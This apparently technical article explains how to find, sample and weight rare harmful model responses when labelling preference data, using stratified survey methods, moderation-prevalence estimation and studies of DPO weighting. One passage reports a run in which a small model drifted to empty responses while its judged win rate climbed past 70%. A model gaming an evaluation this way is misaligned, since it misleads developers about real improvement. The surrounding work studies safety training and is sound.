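Average accuracy can hide these failures, especially when the subset is very small. Dharmasiri and colleagues scored examples by how hard they are to learn and found that very small subsets of easy examples usually gave better average accuracy than subsets of hard ones. Yet the easy subsets gave much lower worst-group accuracy than random subsets. If a minority makes up 5% of the test data and accuracy on it falls from 60% to 30%, the average drops by only 1.5 percentage points. For a harmful group that makes up 0.4% of the data, even a fall from 100% to zero would lower the average by only 0.4 points.

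### Selecting by difficulty

The score in that last test, called EL2N, measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. It was much better than embedding distance at finding minority examples, because classifiers tend to get them wrong. It therefore matters a lot whether selection keeps the easiest or the hardest examples. In the easiest tenth of the UrbanCars data, the misleading object was 2.0 times as common in its usual class as overall, compared with only 1.54 times in the hardest tenth.

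Many selection methods discard the hardest examples because some of them are mislabelled or too strange to learn from. Examples from a rare class can also score as hard, because the model has had little chance to learn that class. *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of discarding hard examples on a version of the CIFAR-10 image collection in which some classes are much rarer than others. Removing the 20% of images with the highest EL2N scores, a measure of difficulty, left the largest class with 91% of its images and the minority class with only 58%.

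Zhang and colleagues set a separate selection rate for each class, with higher rates for classes that are harder on average. They found that using the same rate for every class did worse than letting it vary, even on the original CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size.

Keeping only the hardest examples also has problems. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that it gave good worst-group accuracy only when the subset contained more than about 10% of the data for Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and more than 40% for MetaShift and CivilComments. When they took the same number of examples from each group in Waterbirds and UrbanCars, choosing the hardest ones gave results similar to or worse than choosing at random. Leaving out the hardest 3% of the data helped in several cases where subsets of hard examples had done very badly.

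This suggests that once a developer has found a group of harmful responses, a random sample of them may be better for preference labelling than the most extreme ones.

A developer can't calculate EL2N before labelling because, like a pair's loss, it requires the correct label. They would have to estimate it from labelled responses with similar embeddings.

### Whether the embedding separates the rare group

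The results for PDPS and for the classifiers seem to conflict, possibly because the rare groups differ in how much they stand out. Hajra and colleagues used requests that a model should refuse, and an embedding can easily separate refusals from instructions. Minority examples in UrbanCars can differ from the majority only in one object beside the car.

Harmful responses can be of either type. If a model normally refuses a request and occasionally complies, diversity selection is likely to select the responses that comply. A response that gives a dose with an extra zero is more like the minority in UrbanCars, so diversity selection will probably do no better than chance at finding it, however large the pool.

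The classifier results don't prove that the embeddings had no information about the minorities. A minority that forms its own tight cluster would look typical when scored by distance to the nearest cluster centre, because it lies close to its own centre. Distance from the class average is a fairer test, because a small separate group within a class would usually lie far from the average. That score was also near chance on UrbanCars, which is better evidence that the embedding didn't separate the minority there.

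Hajra and colleagues suspect that a better embedding would separate unsafe responses more clearly than theirs did. That may be true for refusals, but it seems less likely for subtler differences, since fine-tuning hardly helped on UrbanCars in the classifier experiments.

A developer can test an embedding before relying on it by mixing some known harmful responses with ordinary responses to the same prompts, ranking them all by distance, and checking whether the harmful ones come near the top. A good result is evidence only for the kinds of harm tested, and a developer who can already recognise those harms could select such responses directly.

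### Selecting by uncertainty

Selection by uncertainty chooses the cases where the current model is least sure, in the hope that the model will learn more from each label. It doesn't depend on distances between responses. Oh and colleagues compared one such method with random selection when training small language models with DPO. The method first picks the prompts on which the model's own responses are least predictable, then the response pairs from those prompts with the largest gap between the two rewards implied by the model's probabilities.

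One set of experiments used prompts and preferences about harmlessness. Each cell in the table shows two win rates against the starting model, the first for random selection and the second for uncertainty-based selection, both averaged over three runs.

| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 86.3% / 87.5% | 60.2% / 60.5% | 54.9% / 75.9% |
| DeBERTa | 73.7% / 96.5% | 97.9% / 96.7% | 78.9% / 97.4% |
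| Skywork | 77.1% / 72.7% | 60.9% / 61.5% | 73.6% / 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5% / 78.5% | 85.1% / 66.4% | 68.5% / 65.1% |

Random selection and uncertainty-based selection each won six of the twelve comparisons. Random selection won all three comparisons judged by GPT-5-mini, one of them by almost 19 points. Uncertainty-based selection took about 20 times as long per round of labelling and training, at 181 seconds compared with 9.

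Uncertainty-based selection had its three large advantages over random selection with the Beaver and DeBERTa judges, where the random runs varied widely. Training appears to have collapsed in some of those runs, leaving the model unable to do ordinary tasks. With the DeBERTa judge, for example, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12.4 percentage points on general benchmarks under random selection and 0.4 points under uncertainty-based selection. Uncertainty-based selection may therefore make training more stable for a weak model, but Oh and colleagues found much smaller differences in the other two models.

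These experiments are weak evidence about rare harms, even though the prompts concern harmlessness. A win rate measures how often a judge prefers the new response, and it can rise for bad reasons. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the model eventually gave empty responses, which are harmless but useless, to all 16 sampled prompts, while its win rate rose above 70%.

A win rate is also too coarse to detect rare harmful behaviours. If one method removes a behaviour that affects one response in 1,000 and the other leaves it unchanged, the win rate can change by at most 0.1 percentage points. The results in the table typically varied by several points between runs.

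Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and didn't test selection by diversity. Their results are a good reason not to use uncertainty-based selection by default when the aim is to learn typical preferences.

### Selecting for a large quality gap

Random selection was easier to beat in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which used a much more varied pool. For every prompt, 30 models from 12 families, ranging from about half a billion to 671 billion parameters, each wrote a response. A reward model predicted the quality of each response and how uncertain that prediction was, and a selection rule then chose two responses for a judge to compare.

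The table shows how much a reward model and a language model improved after training on pairs chosen by four of the rules. InfoMax picks the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. DRTS and DeltaUCB are both designed to pick pairs with a large gap in quality. DRTS draws plausible rewards at random and takes the highest and lowest, while DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest gap under optimistic assumptions.

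| Rule | Gain on RewardBench 2, for the reward model | Average gain on four general benchmarks, for the language model | Average judge score of rejected responses, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | 0.297 | 0.016 | 3.16 |
| DRTS | 0.312 | 0.127 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.120 | 2.11 |

Repeated runs suggested that differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2, or 0.008 on the general benchmarks, could be noise. InfoMax was therefore no better than random selection for the reward model and clearly worse for the language model, in line with what Oh and colleagues found for uncertainty. The two quality-gap rules beat random selection on both measures. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by these rules did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs. DeltaUCB also beat random selection for reward models on three other sets of prompts,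 although by only 0.023 on two of them.

The variety of the pool probably explains much of this success. When DRTS could choose only from the 15 largest models, the gain on general benchmarks fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest, the gain was 0.090. The rule needs some poor responses to contrast with the good ones, and weak models produce many of them. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, every candidate came from the model being trained, so the differences in quality were probably much smaller.

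A pool like this is less suitable for finding the rare failures of a particular model. Many of the rejected responses will be ordinary mistakes of weaker models, which the model in training may never make. A rare harmful response from that model would be one of 30 candidates for two places.

The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* rates responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, but not for harmlessness. It labels the response with the higher average as preferred. A response that gives a wrong dose should score lower for truthfulness. But an accurate answer to a dangerous request could score well on all four criteria, while a refusal would probably score badly for instruction following. If a quality-gap rule selected those two responses, the label could train the model to comply with dangerous requests.

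Preference data of this kind can still improve safety overall. In a check on how much results varied between training runs, the reward model's score on the safety category of RewardBench 2 rose by an average of 0.546, more than its score on any of the other five categories. However, the main comparison of selection rules gives only the average over all six. A rule could lower the safety score by 0.1 relative to random selection, raise each of the other five by 0.05, and still have an average 0.025 higher.

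## Deciding how many labels each part of the pool gets

If a safety classifier can flag some of the harmful responses, a developer doesn't have to rely on distance to find them. The developer can split the pool into flagged and unflagged responses and decide how many of each to label. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they study a rare illness or a small minority, and they have worked out how to oversample a small group and still describe the whole population correctly.

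### Random selection within strata

Statisticians once tried to build representative subsets by hand. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) describes how Gini and Galvani had to choose which records of the 1921 Italian census to keep before the rest were destroyed. They picked 29 of 214 districts, aiming to match the national averages on several known characteristics. They found the sample's estimates of the population's natural rate of increase unsatisfactory.

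Neyman showed that this kind of matching generally gives biased estimates unless the quantity of interest is linearly related to the characteristics used for matching. In the Italian data, income and birth rate were far from linearly related. A developer who selects responses by k-medoids takes a similar risk by relying on embeddings.

Neyman recommended dividing the population into strata and choosing at random within each one. The estimate for the whole population is then

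$$\hat{P} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{P}_h$$

where *W_h* is the share of the population in stratum *h* and *P̂_h* is the rate found in the sample from that stratum. This estimate is unbiased whatever the strata are like, provided that every stratum is sampled. The sampling rate can also differ between strata.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

Suppose a pool has 100,000 responses and a classifier flags 1,000 of them. Harmful responses make up 20% of the flagged responses and 0.1% of the rest. That makes 200 harmful responses in the flagged stratum and 99 in the unflagged one, for an overall rate of 0.299%. The developer can afford 2,000 labels. Each label records whether the response is harmful and which response in the pair is better.

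If the developer labels 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged responses, about 102 of the 2,000 will be harmful. Dividing 102 by 2,000 gives a rate of 5.1%, 17 times the true one. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a general way to correct for unequal chances of selection. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* writes their estimator of a total as

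$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{k \in S} \frac{y_k}{\pi_k}$$

Here *S* is the sample, *y_k* is 1 if response *k* is harmful and 0 if not, and *π_k* is its inclusion probability. That probability is 500/1,000 for a flagged response, which gets a weight of 2, and 1,500/99,000 for an unflagged one, which gets a weight of 66. On average, the sample will contain 100 harmful flagged responses and 1.5 harmful unflagged ones, so the expected estimate is 100 × 2 + 1.5 × 66 = 299, the true total.

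The estimator is unbiased because response *k* contributes *y_k*/*π_k* with probability *π_k*, so its expected contribution is *y_k*. This works only if every response has some chance of selection and the developer knows that chance. K-medoids always selects the same responses from the same pool, so most responses have an inclusion probability of zero, and weighting cannot correct for leaving them out.

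The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews and medically examines a sample of US residents, uses the same approach. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Supporting Statement B* (2025) explains that the 2025–2026 survey oversamples children, people aged 65 and over, and non-Hispanic Black people. The designers don't know in advance who lives at an address, so they group homes by the predicted probability that a child or a non-Hispanic Black person lives there. Similarly, a developer uses a safety classifier to predict which responses are likely to be harmful before anyone labels them.

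CDC's *Weighting*, a guide for people who analyse the survey, explains that each participant's basic weight is one divided by their probability of selection. Later steps adjust the weights for people who decline to take part and match the totals to census figures. In 2015–2016, non-Hispanic Black people made up 21.4% of the interviewed sample but 11.9% after weighting. The rate of hypertension among adults was 35.9% before weighting and 32.1% after.

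### Proportional and Neyman allocation

The simplest way to divide the labels is proportional allocation, which samples every stratum at the same rate. The flagged stratum is 1% of the pool, so it would get 20 of the 2,000 labels. Neyman worked out the division that makes the estimated rate most precise. Ignoring a small correction for finite strata, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{P}) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}$$

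where *n_h* is the number of labels in stratum *h* and *S_h* is the standard deviation within it. For a yes-or-no quantity such as harm, *S_h* is √(*P_h*(1 − *P_h*)), which is small when nearly all the responses are alike. It is 0.4 for the flagged stratum and 0.032 for the unflagged one.

Adding one label to a stratum lowers the variance by about *W_h*²*S_h*²/*n_h*². If that amount is larger in one stratum than in another, the developer should move labels there. The best division makes the amounts equal, which happens when

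$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_j N_j S_j}$$

where *n* is the total number of labels and *N_h* is the number of responses in the stratum. This is Neyman allocation. In the example, *N_h S_h* is 400 for the flagged stratum and about 3,129 for the unflagged one, so the flagged stratum gets 227 labels.

The table compares proportional and Neyman allocation with two designs that label more of the flagged responses. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimated harm rate.

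| Flagged responses labelled | Harmful responses found, on average | Standard error, in percentage points | Effective number of labels for typical preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (proportional) | 6 | 0.114 | 2,000 |
| 227 (Neyman) | 47 | 0.079 | 1,810 |
| 500 | 102 | 0.083 | 1,530 |
| 1,000 (all) | 201 | 0.100 | 1,020 |

Neyman allocation finds about eight times as many harmful responses as proportional allocation and estimates their rate more precisely. Proportional allocation would need about 4,160 labels to be as precise. Labelling 500 flagged responses more than doubles the number of harmful examples found with Neyman allocation, and raises the standard error only from 0.079 to 0.083. A developer who wants more examples to train against can therefore oversample the flagged stratum well beyond the Neyman figure with little loss of precision. Because that stratum is so small, labelling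 500 of its responses gives it 25 times as many labels as proportional allocation would, while the unflagged stratum loses only a quarter of its labels.

Oversampling costs more when the labels are also used to learn typical preferences. The last column of the table shows how many labels from a simple random sample would be as informative, assuming that preferences vary about equally in both strata. The figures come from a formula in Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965):

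$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where *w_i* is the weight of response *i*. With 500 flagged labels, the sample of 2,000 is worth about 1,530 random ones. Neyman gave a related warning. If nobody knows at the time of sampling what people will later want to estimate, a badly chosen allocation can be less precise than a proportional one, so proportional allocation is the safest choice.

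The best division also depends on the cost of each label. *Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986) gives the general rule, which divides each stratum's share by the square root of its cost per label. If flagged medical responses needed a doctor who cost four times as much per label as an ordinary labeller, the ratio of their sampling rate to that of unflagged responses should be half what it would be at equal cost. A budget worth 2,000 ordinary labels would then cover about 102 flagged responses and 1,590 unflagged ones.

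### How far to oversample

YouTube has used a similar method to estimate how many of its videos break its rules. Liu (2019) describes it in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*. A classifier scores each video, and past reviews show what share of videos at each score are violations. When violations are rare, the best sampling rate for a video is close to proportional to the square root of that share. Combining this rate with an estimate that weights each score group by its true size more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and made the confidence interval over 30% narrower.

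The harm rate in the example is 200 times as high among flagged responses as among unflagged ones, but under the square-root rule, the developer samples flagged responses only about 14 times as often. A developer who overlooked the square root and sampled in proportion to the harm rate itself would take 1,338 of the 2,000 draws from the flagged stratum, drawing some responses more than once. Only 662 draws would go to the unflagged stratum, and the standard error would rise to 0.122 points, higher than under proportional allocation.

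Pinterest uses a continuous risk score instead of separate strata, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. Each day, the company estimates what share of views go to posts that break a given policy. It samples posts with a weight of

$$w = C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where *C* is the number of views, *s* is the risk score, and *ν* and *γ* control how strongly each one affects selection. The small constant *ε* gives every post that was viewed some chance of selection, however low its score. A language model then labels the selected posts. The risk score never serves as a label, and the estimate corrects for each post's chance of selection.

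In production, Dobi and colleagues use *ν* = 1 and *γ* = 1. In three policy areas, these settings raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising *γ* from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. At *γ* = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at *γ* = 1, because a few low-scoring posts had very large weights. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest *γ* that finds enough violations.

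### Using a cheap classifier first

Kalton and Anderson describe two-phase sampling, in which researchers give a large sample a cheap but imperfect test, use the results to form strata, and then make the expensive measurement on only part of each stratum. For a developer, the large sample is the pool, the cheap test is the classifier and the expensive measurement is the label.

If running the classifier on the whole pool costs too much, the developer can use a plan from *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (Deming, 1959): run the classifier only on a random preliminary sample, then thin each stratum of that sample to the size that Neyman allocation gives. The developer then also has to estimate the size of each stratum in the full pool, which makes the final result less precise.

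Kalton and Anderson cite later advice from Deming that the expensive measurement should cost at least six times as much as the cheap test, and preferably at least 40 times. Human labels easily meet this condition. Suppose a label costs 1 dollar and the classifier costs one cent per response. Classifying the whole pool then costs 1,000 dollars, as much as 1,000 extra labels. Even with those extra labels, a simple random sample of 3,000 responses would contain only about nine harmful ones and give a standard error of 0.100 points, so the classifier is still the better purchase. If an AI judge provides the labels for less than a cent each, the classifier has to be far cheaper to be worth using.

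The classifier must also be reasonably accurate. Kalton and Anderson, like Kish, conclude that oversampling greatly improves precision only if the rare group is concentrated in the oversampled strata and those strata contain a substantial part of it. In the next table, the pool still contains 299 harmful responses and the classifier still flags 1,000 responses, but the number of harmful responses it catches varies.

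| Harmful responses flagged, out of 299 | Flagged responses labelled under Neyman allocation | Labels needed under proportional allocation for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84 | 2,210 |
| 100 | 127 | 2,580 |
| 200 | 227 | 4,160 |
| 285 | 554 | 16,400 |

If the classifier catches only a third of the harmful responses, 2,000 labels that oversample flagged responses give about as precise an estimate of the harm rate as 2,580 labels allocated proportionally. Oversampling may still be worthwhile for training, because 10% of the flagged responses would be harmful, compared with 0.2% of the others.

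A developer can catch more of the harmful responses by lowering the classifier's threshold. Kalton and Anderson mention a similar approach in a study of deafness in children. The first test, done at home, used a lower cutoff for significant hearing loss than the later laboratory test, so that fewer deaf children would be missed.

Suppose a lower threshold flags another 4,000 responses, 60 of them harmful, which leaves 39 harmful responses among the remaining 95,000. Treating all 5,000 flagged responses as one stratum lowers the standard error to 0.068 points, but the sample under Neyman allocation contains only about 39 harmful responses instead of 47, because a smaller share of the flagged stratum is harmful. Keeping the 4,000 borderline responses as a separate stratum improves both figures. Neyman allocation gives 285 labels to the original flagged stratum, 346 to the borderline one and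 1,369 to the rest. The sample then contains about 63 harmful responses, and the standard error is 0.063 points.

More strata don't always help. Liu suggests that each stratum have enough positive and negative cases, and cites advice to use no more than six or seven strata. If the score bands were very narrow, many would contain no known harmful responses, and the developer couldn't estimate their harm rates reliably.

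### What the classifier misses

In the original two-stratum example, only one in 1,000 unflagged responses is harmful, but these make up 99 of the pool's 299 harmful responses. Kalton and Anderson warn that when most of the population is in the unflagged stratum, even a tiny rate of missed cases can amount to a large part of the rare group.

A developer who labelled only flagged responses would estimate the harm rate at 0.2% instead of 0.299%, and labelling more flagged responses would never correct the error. Correcting it requires labelling some unflagged responses, even though only 1 in 1,000 of them is harmful.

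Neyman considered a similar shortcut in a survey of Polish workers. If 60% of people in one stratum were workers and only 5% in another, a researcher might want to leave out the second stratum. Neyman advised against doing this as a general rule, because the second stratum might contain as many workers as the first, with very different family lives. Harmful responses that a classifier misses are also likely to differ from those it catches. For example, a classifier trained on excessive doses may miss dangerous combinations of drugs.

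Labelling 1,500 unflagged responses avoids the systematic error, but the result depends heavily on chance. Each labelled response represents 66 unflagged ones, so one or two harmful responses in the sample have to represent all 99 missed harms. The next table shows what the developer might find, assuming the estimate for the flagged stratum is exactly right.

| Harmful responses found among 1,500 unflagged | Probability | Estimated harmful responses in the pool |
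|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 200 |
| 1 | 33% | 266 |
| 2 | 25% | 332 |
| 3 or more | 19% | 398 or more |

When the developer finds none, the result also looks more reliable than it is. The usual formula estimates the variation within a stratum from the sample, so it treats the unflagged stratum as having no variation. It then gives a standard error of 0.018 points instead of 0.083, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.165% to 0.235%, which doesn't include the true rate. In Liu's simulation with 1,000 samples, the estimated standard error was on average 40% too small when the sample contained no violations from the low-risk group.

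YouTube handled this with a stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary cases to each stratum before calculating the uncertainty. A developer can also do a quick check by hand: if 1,500 random responses contain no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/1,500, or 0.2%, at the 95% confidence level. In a stratum of 99,000, that could mean 198 harmful responses, almost as many as the classifier flagged.

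The 102 harmful responses also represent the pool's harm unevenly. About 100 come from the two thirds that the classifier recognises, and only one or two from the third that it misses. By Kish's formula, the 102 describe the pool's harmful responses about as well as 13 chosen at random would. They could still be good training data against the kinds of harm the classifier recognises, but not against the kinds it misses.

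### Keeping some labels for the unflagged part

Neyman allocation can leave the unflagged stratum without labels because it relies on each stratum's true harm rate, which the developer has to estimate from an earlier round or a small pilot sample. If the developer labels 200 unflagged responses in a pilot, there is an 82% chance that none will be harmful. If none are, the estimated standard deviation is zero and Neyman allocation gives the stratum no labels, so the developer would never collect the data that could correct the estimate.

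Smaller errors in the estimated rates matter much less. If the developer believed that 50% of flagged responses were harmful instead of 20%, Neyman allocation would give the flagged group 276 labels instead of 227, which would hardly change the precision.

Liu recommends drawing part of the sample in the population's original proportions, which is the same defensive mixing that developers can use when generating a pool. The suggested share is between 0.1 and 0.5. With a share of 0.5, the developer would label 1,000 of the 2,000 responses by choosing them at random from the whole pool, so about 990 labels would go to unflagged responses whatever the pilot found. The design with 500 flagged labels already exceeds that minimum, since it gives the unflagged stratum 1,500.

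Labelling mistakes also matter most in the unflagged stratum. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of posts break a policy and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the acceptable ones, about half of all apparent violations are false alarms. The unflagged stratum in the example has the same harm rate, so with the same labelling error its 1,500 labels would produce about 1.5 false alarms and 1.5 real finds. Each has a weight of 66, so the estimated number of missed harms would double from 99 to 198. A labeller who overlooked 10% of the harmful responses would lower the estimate by only about 10%.

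A developer could remedy this by having an expert check every unflagged response that a labeller marks as harmful. This would take little work because there would usually be only about three such responses. Pinterest does a similar check when its system raises an alert. Specialists review the violations that most influence the estimate before the company accepts the change as real.

Unfinished labelling can cause another error. If labellers start with the flagged responses and finish only 750 of the 1,500 unflagged ones, each of those 750 should stand for 132 responses instead of 66. A developer who kept the old weights would count only half of the missed harms. Liu recommends calculating each stratum's rate from the labels that have arrived, which corrects the weights automatically. This assumes that, within a stratum, harmful responses are no more likely than others to be left unlabelled.

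The division of labels also needs updating as the model changes. Suppose a round of training removes 90% of the harm that the classifier recognises and none of the harm that it misses. If the model then produces a new pool with the same number of flagged responses, only 20 of them will be harmful, and 99 of the pool's 119 harmful responses will be unflagged. Neyman allocation would give the flagged stratum 86 labels instead of 227.

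## Weighting the selected responses in training

Weighting determines how much each labelled response counts in training, and it can be chosen separately from which responses are labelled. In the earlier example, labelling 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged responses raised the harmful share from 0.3% in the pool of 100,000 to 5.1% among the labelled responses. Weighting each response by the inverse of its inclusion probability returns harmful responses to 0.3% of the total weight.

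Those weights are right for estimating how often harm occurs. In training they may defeat the purpose of oversampling, because harmful responses then count no more than they would in a random sample.

Leaving the weights equal also skews the training data, because each flagged response then counts 33 times as much, relative to an unflagged one, as it does in the pool. The 400 or so labelled responses that the classifier flagged wrongly get this extra weight, but the harmful responses that it missed do not.

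### A cost-weighted objective

A developer can instead correct for selection and then add the emphasis on harm openly:

$$\hat{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{c_i\,\ell_\theta(i)}{\pi_i}$$

Here *S* is the set of labelled responses, ℓ_θ(*i*) is the loss on the pair that contains response *i*, and *π_i* is the inclusion probability of response *i*. The harm cost *c_i* is 1 for an ordinary response and higher for a harmful one. As before, dividing by *π_i* corrects for the selection, so on average the sum equals the cost-weighted loss on the whole pool.

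With a harm cost of 50, the pool's 299 harmful responses have a total weight of 14,950 and the other 99,701 have a weight of one each, so harmful responses make up 13% of the total weight. The table shows how selection and weighting combine.

| Flagged / unflagged labels | Weights | Harmful responses labelled | Their share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 1,980 (proportional) | Equal | 6 | 0.3% |
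| 20 / 1,980 (proportional) | Harm cost of 50 | 6 | 13% |
| 500 / 1,500 | Equal | 102 | 5.1% |
| 500 / 1,500 | Inverse inclusion probability | 102 | 0.3% |
| 500 / 1,500 | Inverse inclusion probability × harm cost of 50 | 102 | 13% |

Both designs can give harmful responses 13% of the weight, but proportional selection puts all of it on about six responses, while oversampling spreads it over 102. Under oversampling, a harmful flagged response has a weight of 100 and a harmful unflagged one has a weight of 3,300. With this weighting, the 2,000 labels are equivalent to about 550 equally weighted ones by Kish's formula.

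### Which responses to sample for this objective

The objective also implies a best way to sample. Write *a_i* for the harm cost times the loss, and suppose the developer selects each response independently. The variance of the sum is then

$$\text{Var}(\hat{L}) = \sum_i a_i^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right)$$

Raising *π_i* slightly lowers the variance at a rate of *a_i*²/*π_i*². As with Neyman allocation, the best design makes these rates equal, which happens when

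$$\pi_i = n\,\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$$

where *n* is the expected number of labels and no probability can exceed 1. The developer should therefore sample in proportion to harm cost times loss. To make the training steps themselves less noisy, the size of each pair's gradient replaces its loss.

Neither the harm nor the loss is known before labelling, so the developer has to use the root mean square of *a* among responses with similar classifier scores. If every pair has about the same loss, the root mean square is √(0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 50²), or 22.4, for flagged responses and 1.87 for unflagged ones. The developer should then sample flagged responses at 12 times the rate of unflagged ones, which gives them about 216 of the 2,000 labels, close to the 227 they get under Neyman allocation.

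Raising the harm cost further barely changes the answer. The ratio of the two rates can't exceed 14, the value given by the square-root rule, because a higher harm cost also makes the missed harms in the unflagged stratum more important. Labelling 500 flagged responses is therefore worthwhile only for the extra examples of harm.

### Who sets the harm cost

The pool contains no information about the right harm cost. A cost of 50 means the developer would accept a given increase in loss on 50 ordinary pairs to avoid the same increase on one harmful pair. That is a judgement about people's safety and the model's usefulness, and an engineer who tunes the cost to improve a benchmark score makes it implicitly. Whoever is accountable for releasing the model should set the cost instead, with advice from specialists such as pharmacists.

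The weight given to each case should depend on how badly it could hurt someone, whether the damage is reversible, and how much useful help the model might lose. It should not increase with how often the harm occurs, because the sum over the pool already counts every case.

A developer could start with existing severity labels and give each level its own weight. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of response pairs with safety labels, rates severity as minor, moderate or severe. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), these levels reflect how widely a harm spreads and how much intervention it requires.

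It's worth training with several penalties for harm and comparing the harm avoided with the help lost at each. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) made a similar comparison between sets of policies, using different weights for harm reduction, expense and public priorities. Equal weights favoured one or two policies of low to moderate cost. Emphasising harm reduction gave one of the largest expected reductions in harm, but at by far the greatest expense.

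### From responses to pairs

Each selected response needs a second response to form a preference pair. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model, paired the best- and worst-scored responses to each prompt. An AI judge scored the responses to safety prompts from 1 to 5. The developers dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't learn to prefer a certain length.

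The best of several responses may still be harmful. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) therefore skips any prompt that has no safe candidate. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) requires the preferred response to pass a safety threshold and the gap between the two safety scores to be large enough.

Dividing by the inclusion probability corrects for how the developer selected the first response, but not for how they chose its partner. If the partner is always the safest response available, the weighted loss estimates the loss on pairs of that kind, not on random pairs from the pool.

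In DPO, each pair has a single weight, so a weight of 50 multiplies both the push away from the rejected response and the push towards the chosen one. If the chosen response is a flat refusal, the weight promotes refusing as strongly as it discourages the dangerous dose. Before weighting a pair by harm, the developer therefore needs a separate safety label for each response, which is the format *BSO* (2026) uses.

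| Chosen response | Rejected response | Effect of extra weight | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful | Discourages the harm and promotes the safe answer's wording | Apply the harm cost |
| Harmful | Safe | Trains towards the harm | Check the label |
| Harmful | Harmful | Favours one harmful answer over another | Find a safe partner |
| Safe | Safe | Teaches an ordinary preference more strongly | Use a cost of 1 |

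Training can also weight the preferred and rejected responses in a pair differently. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts the strength of training on each response according to a measure of how well the model has captured it. It reports an 8.01% safety improvement over other methods for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct on the StrongREJECT benchmark.

DPO already gives more influence to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, but this doesn't reflect how much each ranking matters. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs. In one, the responses differ greatly in quality and the model gives the correct ranking a 50% probability. In the other, the responses are almost equally good and the probability is 8%. DPO scales the gradient by 0.50 for the important pair and 0.92 for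 the trivial one. The paper corrects this by weighting each pair by its reward gap, and weighting by harm does the same for safety.

### Whether weights change what a large network learns

A weighted loss doesn't always produce a different model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted models classified images in about the same proportions as an unweighted one. Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, and weighting the loss didn't reverse it.

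The effect of weighting fades partly because of the shape of the loss. Once a model ranks a pair correctly by a margin of *m*, the pair's gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−*m*). A weight of 50 has the same effect on the gradient as reducing *m* by 3.9, since e^3.9 is about 50. Training therefore pushes the pair's margin about 3.9 points higher than it would without the weight. That difference matters when typical margins are around 3, but very little once they have grown to 100. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of this fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

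This argument applies only if the network can fit every pair and training continues for long enough. Penalising large parameters, a common way to limit overfitting, restored part of the effect of weighting in Byrd and Lipton's tests. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 passes to settle, but developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Most reward models train for a single pass, so weighting probably still affects them.

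In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the effect of weighting early in training. They trained a small network on images of four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Under the ordinary loss, the network separated the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With a weighted loss, it separated all four by about step 70. In a simplified model that they could analyse exactly, the weights changed the order of learning but not the final result.

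In that model, weights based on the square root of the imbalance were enough to even out the speed of learning. Ordinary responses in the example pool outnumber harmful ones by 333 to 1, so this rule would suggest weighting harmful responses about 18 times as heavily, though it doesn't account for how bad the harm is.

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes the opposite timing for reward models, starting rare examples at a low weight and raising it during training. Liu reports no experiments, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis's results suggest that the low starting weight would delay learning about rare harms. If training makes only one pass over the data, the model might not have enough time to catch up.

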